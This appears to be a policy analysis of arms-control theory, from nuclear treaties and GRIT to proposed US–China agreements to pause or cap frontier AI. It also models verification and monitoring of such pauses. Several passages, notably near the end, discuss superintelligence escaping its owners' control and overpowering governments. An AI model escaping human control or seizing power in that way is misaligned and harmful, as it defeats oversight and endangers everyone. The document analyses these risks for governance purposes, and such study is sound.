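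Demanding rules can work when someone can enforce them. For over 20 years, oil tanker operators ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. From 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, but this kind of enforcement isn't available against nuclear-armed states.

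The argument applies especially to the Chinese hotline. The 2008 agreement allows such a long time to respond that China may not have broken it when it refused the call in 2023. China could comply fully with the agreement, and the hotline could still be useless in a crisis.

### Fewer warheads or a smaller chance of war?

Shallow measures, which change states' behaviour little, can still be valuable. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much of the possible joint benefit it captures, but because this is hard to measure, they use the change in states' behaviour as a substitute. The two correspond fairly well for tariffs but may not for a hotline, because a small change in behaviour might prevent an enormous loss. *Beyond the Hotline* reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, called better crisis management "absolutely essential"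 because he expected the world to have tens of thousands of nuclear weapons for decades.

The yearly chance of a war that begins with a false alarm is roughly

f × m × w,

where f is the number of serious false alarms in a year, m is the chance that nobody discovers the mistake in time, and w is the chance that the leader then fires. Suppose there is one such alarm every five years, and m and w are both 10%. The chance of war is then 0.2% a year, or about 9.5% over 50 years. If more time to decide halves m, the 50-year figure falls to about 4.9%.

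A 70% cut in the weapons used might save fewer lives than halving the chance of war, and it would be far harder to negotiate. By Baum's figures, a war with 1,200 weapons would still cause half as much cooling as one with 4,000, and either would be a global catastrophe. But cuts can also make war less likely if they remove missiles that a state must fire early or lose.

This argument is weakened because nobody knows the values of f, m and w, or how much any measure changes them. A state cannot verify that a hotline has reduced the risk by a tenth in the way it can verify that a rival has scrapped 500 missiles. Taking missiles off alert should have a larger effect than most other measures, since it gives leaders more time even if nobody answers the hotline. It also requires more of the armed forces, which may be why so many missiles are still on alert.

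### Do small measures relieve the pressure for larger ones?

Some supporters of disarmament worry that modest agreements let governments look responsible while they keep their arsenals. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is good evidence for this. It followed years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. Testing then moved underground, the protests faded, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

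In other cases states have adopted small and large measures together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up risk reduction centres, three months before they signed the INF Treaty. They then used the centres to exchange the notifications that the treaty required.

The worry that a modest measure will make a larger one less likely matters more when the larger one had a good chance of adoption. Suppose a modest measure removes 10% of the risk and a deep treaty would remove 50%. If the treaty has a 5% chance of adoption, its expected reduction in risk is 2.5%, so the modest measure is worth having even if it rules the treaty out. If the treaty has a 40% chance, its expected reduction is 20%, and the modest measure does more harm than good if it cuts that chance by more than about half.

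Deep cuts look unlikely at the moment and few voters are demanding them, so a hotline or a notification agreement would do little to weaken pressure for cuts. Talks about talks deserve more suspicion, given how little the five recognised nuclear powers have achieved in their regular meetings. The dialogue the three presidents promised at Shenzhen could achieve as little unless it produces something that others can check, such as notice from China of every long-range missile test.

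## Do small first commitments lead to larger ones?

Governments often accept a small measure in the hope that it will lead to a bigger one. The parties to the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, for example, promised in its preamble to keep negotiating until they had ended all tests for all time. Theorists give several reasons why a first step might help but disagree about how large it should be.

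### Dividing a bargain into small pieces

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second could keep their money instead, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns making 100 payments of $10,000, neither ever risks more than $10,000, and anyone who withholds one payment to save $10,000 puts all the later ones at risk. Schelling also recommended practising on minor issues, because he thought a history of successful bargains would let a government propose a new one without looking too eager. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow are said to fear looking too eager now.

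The scheme can fail because nobody has a selfish reason to make the hundredth payment, since no later payment depends on it. If both people expect cheating on the hundredth payment, they have no reason to make the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier payment. The economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews showed in 2000 that a bonus for finishing can solve this problem. For example, the bonus could be the large increase in a homeless shelter's value once it is complete.

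*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005) tested these ideas on groups of three. Each player had six chips, worth 10 cents each if kept. Each chip put in the common pot earned every member 5 cents, and in some games each member also got a 10-cent bonus if the pot reached 12 chips. If players could give only once, selfish players would give nothing. With four rounds and the bonus, they could each give one chip a round and stop if anyone failed to give. A player who kept to this plan would earn 90 cents, while one who cheated would earn at most 85.

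Players gave significantly more over four rounds than in one, with or without the bonus. Their early giving was just as high when they could not see what the others had given. So small steps helped, but apparently not just because players were checking on each other, which Schelling's explanation requires.

In nuclear disarmament, the incentive to cheat is greatest at the end, because a few hidden bombs are most valuable once everyone else has none. Schelling's method is therefore better suited to cutting warheads from 5,000 to 1,000 than from ten to zero.

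### Concessions that invite a reply

Schelling's method starts with a deal, but the American psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a way to begin when rivals could not agree on anything. In October 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union ended an informal halt to nuclear testing, he told a student peace group at Harvard that every move in the Cold War drew a matching military reaction, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). This gave him some hope that friendly moves might be matched too. Early that year, the Soviet Union had released two American airmen whose spy plane it had shot down, and John F. Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had stopped. Osgood noticed that newspapers in each country then described the other country less harshly.

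In a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, Osgood called his plan graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not its rival has promised anything, and invites a response. If the rival responds well, the next concession can be larger. The state keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout. Each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*.

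But an aggressive state might also make small concessions, to put its victim off guard. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model that a concession should reassure a rival only if an aggressive state would be less willing than a peaceful one to make it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses simple numbers to model two states that face an early issue and then a main one. On the main issue, a peaceful state gets 2 if both hold back, 1 if it arms alone, 0 if both arm and −1 if only its rival arms, so it is playing a stag hunt. An aggressive state gets 1 if both hold back and 2 if it arms alone, so it is playing a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state knows which kind its rival is. The early issue has the same payoffs multiplied by s, the size of the first step.

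Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is peaceful. If they faced only the main issue, holding back would be worth 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0 to a peaceful state, and arming would be worth 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, so even two peaceful states would arm. A first step can change this. The table gives each state's expected total from both issues, assuming that peaceful rivals concede and that everyone takes a concession as proof of peaceful aims.

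| Size of first step (s) | Peaceful state concedes / refuses | Aggressive state concedes / refuses | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.20 | Little, because both kinds would concede |
| 0.8 | 0.67 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.53 | That a state which concedes is peaceful |
| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 | Nothing, because neither kind would concede |

When s is 0.8, an aggressive state that concedes to a peaceful rival gets 0.8 now and 2 later by betraying that rival on the main issue. If it concedes to another aggressive state, it loses 0.8. Conceding is therefore worth 1/3 × 2.8 − 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.40 on average. Refusing is worth 1/3 × 1.6 = 0.53, because the state can exploit a peaceful rival at once. The aggressive state therefore refuses, which reveals that it is aggressive.

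If t is the chance that the rival is peaceful, and t is below one half, a first step separates the two kinds of state when

2t ≤ s ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Kydd showed that a suitable step exists however little the states trust each other, though it may be hard to find when trust is low. When the level of trust (t) is one third, any step size (s) between 0.67 and 2 works, but when t is 0.1, s must be between 0.20 and 0.25. A government that slightly misjudged its rival's suspicions would then offer too little or too much.

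This is a problem for Osgood's plan, because an aggressive state can usually take a small, easily reversed step at little risk. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but he could have resumed them at any time, and the United States carried on testing. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was harder to dismiss, because the cuts would make a surprise attack on Western Europe much more difficult.

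Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played for real money. Peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the concessions when the first step was smallest and nearly 85% when it was largest. Peaceful pairs co-operated most on the main issue after a medium-sized first step, as Kydd predicted. But when trust started at one in three, 60 to 80% of peaceful pairs failed to co-operate, even after a medium-sized step.

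### What followed the first steps

Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and in 1963 he tried something like the plan in it. In a speech on 10 June he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. The hotline agreement followed ten days later, and the partial test ban in August. That autumn both countries supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and in April 1964 both announced cuts in the production of nuclear explosive material. Nikita Khrushchev called such steps "a policy of reciprocal example". According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, the two governments consulted informally about them but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

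These steps built on each other. The promise about weapons in orbit became part of the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then on long-range missiles followed. But the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both leaders, and their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so Kennedy's speech may only have sped up an agreement that was already close. The steps also put no limits on missile building, and the Soviet Union built long-range missiles faster in the later 1960s than before.

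Progress from SALT to START was much slower. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and their combined stock of long-range warheads more than doubled by 1990. START, signed in 1991, finally required deep cuts. Its negotiators could use SALT's definitions and its rule against interfering with satellites, along with inspection methods from the INF Treaty.

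SALT also strengthened opponents of arms control. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes how the agreements of the 1970s produced a backlash instead of momentum. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of American hawks, argued that the Soviet Union was using arms control to lull the West while it gained nuclear superiority. Ronald Reagan, a committee member, became president in 1981. Supporters of New START similarly hoped that it would lead to deeper cuts, but Gallagher notes that the difficulty of ratifying it left them pessimistic about any further treaty.

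Because the treaties depended on each other, one reversal could cause another. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It never came into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Later treaties still set lower limits, which lasted until New START expired in 2026.

The fastest nuclear cuts came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup against Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev matched most of these steps eight days later. The START treaty had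 taken nine years to negotiate and took three more to come into force.

In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood counts both Kennedy and Bush as users of Osgood's approach and suggests that it could help restart arms control between the United States and Russia. Bush had unusually good conditions for it. He feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of thousands of small, portable weapons, and his army had little use for missiles that would have landed in a newly united Germany.

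Bush and Gorbachev could act quickly because they needed no inspectors, no agreed text and no Senate vote. For the same reasons, neither side could be sure the other had finished. Russia later reported that it had eliminated about three-quarters of its short-range weapons, but it never published how many it had started with. American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not keep all its promises. In 2023 Russia began moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, which had sent its last Soviet warheads back to Russia in 1996.

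The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests, which followed the partial test ban, has had some effect although it is still not in force. Its monitoring stations are operating, and in the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty comes into force. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which Vladimir Putin described as mirroring the American position. Osgood had expected rivals to imitate each other's restraint, but in this case Russia imitated the American refusal to ratify.

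### Clauses that make it easier to sign

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. This protects states that join early, because none has to give up testing while an important rival remains free to test. But it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93%, but the missing four might be the states that matter most. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, Russia and India.

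Time limits and withdrawal rights reassure a state that it will not be trapped.

| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | The state must explain what extraordinary events justify leaving |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The same |
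| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year | No notice in the first 4 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | No exit during a war |

A notice period gives the other parties time to change a government's mind. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States persuaded it in talks to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 North Korea announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained.

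In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how states should end a cap on the computing power used to train AI. The older treaties in the study offer little guidance because none has a test for when its purpose has been achieved. Among the tests Finke considers, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. If the cap ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

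Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During those years a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised little more than research on the ozone layer. It led two years later to the Montreal Protocol, which members then tightened. Under Finke's plan, however, the restrictions would apply from the first day. The plan's weak point is that a state that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire.

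A party could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider overtook them. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most agreements require longer notice. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

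A treaty can also let its members exceed its limits without leaving. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 allowed this if a country that had not signed built bigger ships. They used this clause in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, and raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaty stayed in force but then restrained very little.

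Other clauses would increase a state's duties when danger grows. Rhodes and Kemp propose research on "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly step up their efforts if scientists detected early signs of a catastrophe. They focus mainly on environmental dangers and point out that the climate treaties have no procedure for responding to an approaching tipping point. A government that thinks the warning will probably never come gives up little by signing. If a duty would cost it $100 billion and has a 10% chance of taking effect, the expected cost is $10 billion.

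When the warning comes, however, the state faces the full $100 billion and has a strong incentive to dispute the evidence. The trigger therefore needs to work without a new agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a clause. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Scientists would find it harder to define a trigger for an ice sheet, and by the time they were sure it had been met, it might be too late to act.

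### Easy exit or irreversible cuts?

An exit clause that persuades one state to sign may make its rivals reluctant to disarm. If a government can leave on three months' notice, the others will want to keep spare warheads in case it does. But a state that cannot leave legally may cheat instead, which is worse for the others because they get no warning.

How much notice the others need depends on how quickly the departing state could rearm. Let N be the notice period in months, B the time the departing state then needs to build what the treaty banned, and R the time the others need to respond. They are safe if

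N + B ≥ R.

Suppose the other states need 12 months to respond when one state leaves a treaty. If the departing state has destroyed its missiles and closed the factories, it might need 36 months to rearm, and three months' notice is plenty. If it has kept its warheads in a store near the missiles, it might need only three months, and the others need at least nine months' notice. Negotiators can therefore make a treaty legally easy to leave if they make rearming slow. Diluting warhead uranium, as Russia did, is one way to slow it.

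The formula assumes that the departing state does not begin until its notice has ended. Even if the state does wait, that may not help much with AI, because a cap on training leaves the chips intact. A state with large data centres could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired, so B would be close to zero and the notice period would have to provide nearly all the warning. Four months might be enough against an outsider that still had to build its data centre, but it is short against a member that already had one.

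### Showing that you will hold back

A state that expects to become much stronger may need to reassure its rivals to keep them from attacking first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Spending money on a gesture would not show that America was peaceful, because an America that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an attack in the meantime and would also be willing to pay. A public promise is more useful because the government is penalized only if it breaks the promise, but the penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty if AI had made that country overwhelmingly powerful. A government's aims might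 also change once it had such power. Kydd's model has a similar problem, because when t is one third, the first step must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the main issue. If the main issue is lasting dominance, no ordinary concession is that large.

A stronger method is to leave something valuable under another country's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Losing the chips might still matter little compared with the gains from dominance, and a dominant United States might take them back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

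The task is easier if rivals are uncertain about American power and intentions, which is more realistic. Suppose a rival would lose 30 units of value from a war now and 100 from being dominated later. It has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the attack, although the rival would still be very worried.

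Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures for this purpose, such as regular diplomacy, instructions built into AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. In 2014, 2021 and 2023, members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen Congress's control over the use of force, but none became law.

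## Could rival powers agree to limit advanced AI?

The United States and China could reassure each other about powerful AI by agreeing not to build it yet. The greatest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Neither country has it, so a freeze wouldn't require either to scrap anything and should be easier to accept than disarmament. But each would give up the chance to build it first, and Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

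### What a limit would cost

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States stopped developing advanced AI, it could lose that lead in about a year. If both countries stopped, the United States would keep its lead, which China would mind more if it expected to catch up than if it expected to fall further behind.

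Both countries would also give up possible weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. James Fearon, who models bargaining and war, doubts that it could do either, because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome simple countermeasures. If he is right, a state that comes second in AI would keep its nuclear deterrent and, by Powell's test, could worry less about its rival's gains.

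Limiting advanced AI could have a far larger economic cost than a moderate climate policy. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Economic growth might speed up much less, since factories and procurement offices would still take time to put new ideas into use. But even if one of two equal economies grew by only 10% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be nearly twice as large as the second after ten years.

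### A ban, a delay or a speed limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The statement leaves open how states would carry out the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the size of training runs but let people keep using today's AI. The sacrifice would resemble the one states made in banning poison gas, because they would renounce a whole capability, though in this case before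 anyone had it.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040 (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

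*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how a deal between America and China would work. Both countries would declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiated detailed rules. Training would then resume under joint regulation, which would require companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could seize its rival's. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them.

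Plan A is mainly a cap, but its joint regulation and exposed data centres put it near the top of the scale, where states hand over authority. Its economic demands are milder than they sound. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that growth would still roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The plan predicts that China would welcome the deal. In its scenario, the United States has both better AI and more chips, so the American lead would grow if the race continued. The plan predicts the strongest opposition from the leading American AI companies, which have the most power to lose.

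Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply only about a 2 to 8% chance that states adopt the plan and keep it in good order for a decade. Friedman objects that the authors mistake a shared interest for a bargain that each side has an incentive to keep, and that they assume the political change the plan needs. The second criticism is fair, since the scenario has the US government acting in the best interests of the world. Models can help assess whether each side would have an incentive to keep the bargain.

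In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that American law limit the speed of AI development. Companies would have to assess risks before they train or use a powerful new model, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can study the results.

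Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that Congress should instead pass a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligence.

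A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of the American lead, by Amodei's estimate. The loss should be smaller than that, because companies could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic already makes its researchers wait 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei's measures begin with American companies and require nothing of China. In an earlier essay, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves and then try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, they would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This makes restraint easier to defend in Washington but gives Beijing less reason to join, because the Americans would slow down only as far as their lead allowed while trying to extend it.

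### When would a state choose to pause?

Critics of a moratorium usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when that assumption holds. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities affect the choice.

The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well. The cost of losing control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead wins with probability

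P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state skips precautions, which adds 0.15 to its capability but creates a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI if it wins. The 15% is a judgement, since nobody has been able to measure this danger. They chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

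Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.6, so each state would then rather pause if the other does too. If the other races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces the danger from its rival's AI, so it will pause only if C is above 8.9.

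The table applies the model's formulas to two equal states and to a pair in which one state's lead (Δ = 0.2) gives it an 88% chance of winning an even contest. The names in brackets come from Roussel and colleagues.

| Result | Cost of losing control, equal states | Cost of losing control, one state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
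| The leader pauses and the follower races ("Subversion") | Does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Equal states that fear losing control a little more than they value winning are in a stag hunt, where each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections or diplomacy could be enough to secure an agreement. When one state is clearly ahead, trust sometimes doesn't help. The leader holds back because it will probably win anyway, but the follower gambles because it will probably lose otherwise. American opponents of a moratorium fear that China would behave in much this way.

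The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, equal states would need a C of 2.9, not 1.6, before a joint pause could hold. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, a C of 0.8 would be enough. Doubling σ lowers the threshold by about as much, because a state that doubts a sprint would succeed has less reason to risk one.

A pause in the model is also less restrictive than a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, and each has an even chance of winning. A ban that lasted for decades would produce no winner, and the model does not include a payoff for that outcome. Its results therefore support careful, slow development, as in Plan A, more strongly than an indefinite ban.

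Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very damaging. They cite a 2023 open letter that more than 30,000 people signed, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain a few days later. These show that many people were worried, but not that any government feared losing control more than it wanted to win. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

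### How long could a pause last?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses only once. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a pause over time and finds that it becomes harder to keep, even if both countries obey it.

In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

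Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, because they can still use them to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that the number of chips doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A secret project that starts later therefore needs less time to catch up, even if the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

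Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each outcome has a value to a country.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over what follows is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and racing subtracts 0.8. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

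If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing and the cheat gets 1.0. With a probability q of being caught, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q,

which is no better than complying if q is at least 32%. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m a month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% therefore requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

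The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need. An amount of monitoring m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept m above about 0.056. That much monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than the country gains from the agreement.

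The pause lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. The table gives this result and several others.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
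| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| A cheating leader also speeds up as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |

The 31.8-month figure results partly from how Gan set up the example. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so by month 31.8 a cheat would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

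These dates are not forecasts. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. A more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks as long as chips accumulate. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would prevent this, but it would limit ordinary uses of AI too. Plan A instead calls for more data centres, which is one reason it needs a way to destroy them. Its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

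The model also treats cheating as deterred once it is unattractive on average, which takes only a 32% chance of detection. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If a government wanted that figure below 10% on the first day of the pause, monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 by Gan's formula, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might well insist on that standard.

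Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. In the example, the pause cannot begin if monitoring costs about 75% more than Gan assumes. There would therefore be no agreement if showing its data centres to a rival harmed a country nearly as much as paying for the inspections. Tools that check compliance without revealing much would help by making inspections both cheaper and safer to accept.

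### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) agrees with most advocates of a US race to superintelligence that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing more dangerous. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might end American democracy.

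A government might race to build a superintelligence even if it sees a risk of losing control of it. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build one. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change their decision, so verification wouldn't have to be perfect.

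Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Two entries in their payoff table appear to be swapped. If we correct them to match the paper's description, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and being left behind 0. A state would then hold back if it saw more than about an 11% chance that its rival would do the same. If being left behind is instead worth −100, the state would need to be about 93% sure.

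The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether losing the race would be much worse than running it. Katzke and Futerman rate the two as almost equally bad, which is reasonable if a race would probably end in war or loss of control. An official who thinks American engineers can control a superintelligence will find −100 more realistic and will want much stronger evidence that China has stopped.

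Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, and add that the United States might lose the race. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry more that a race would worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

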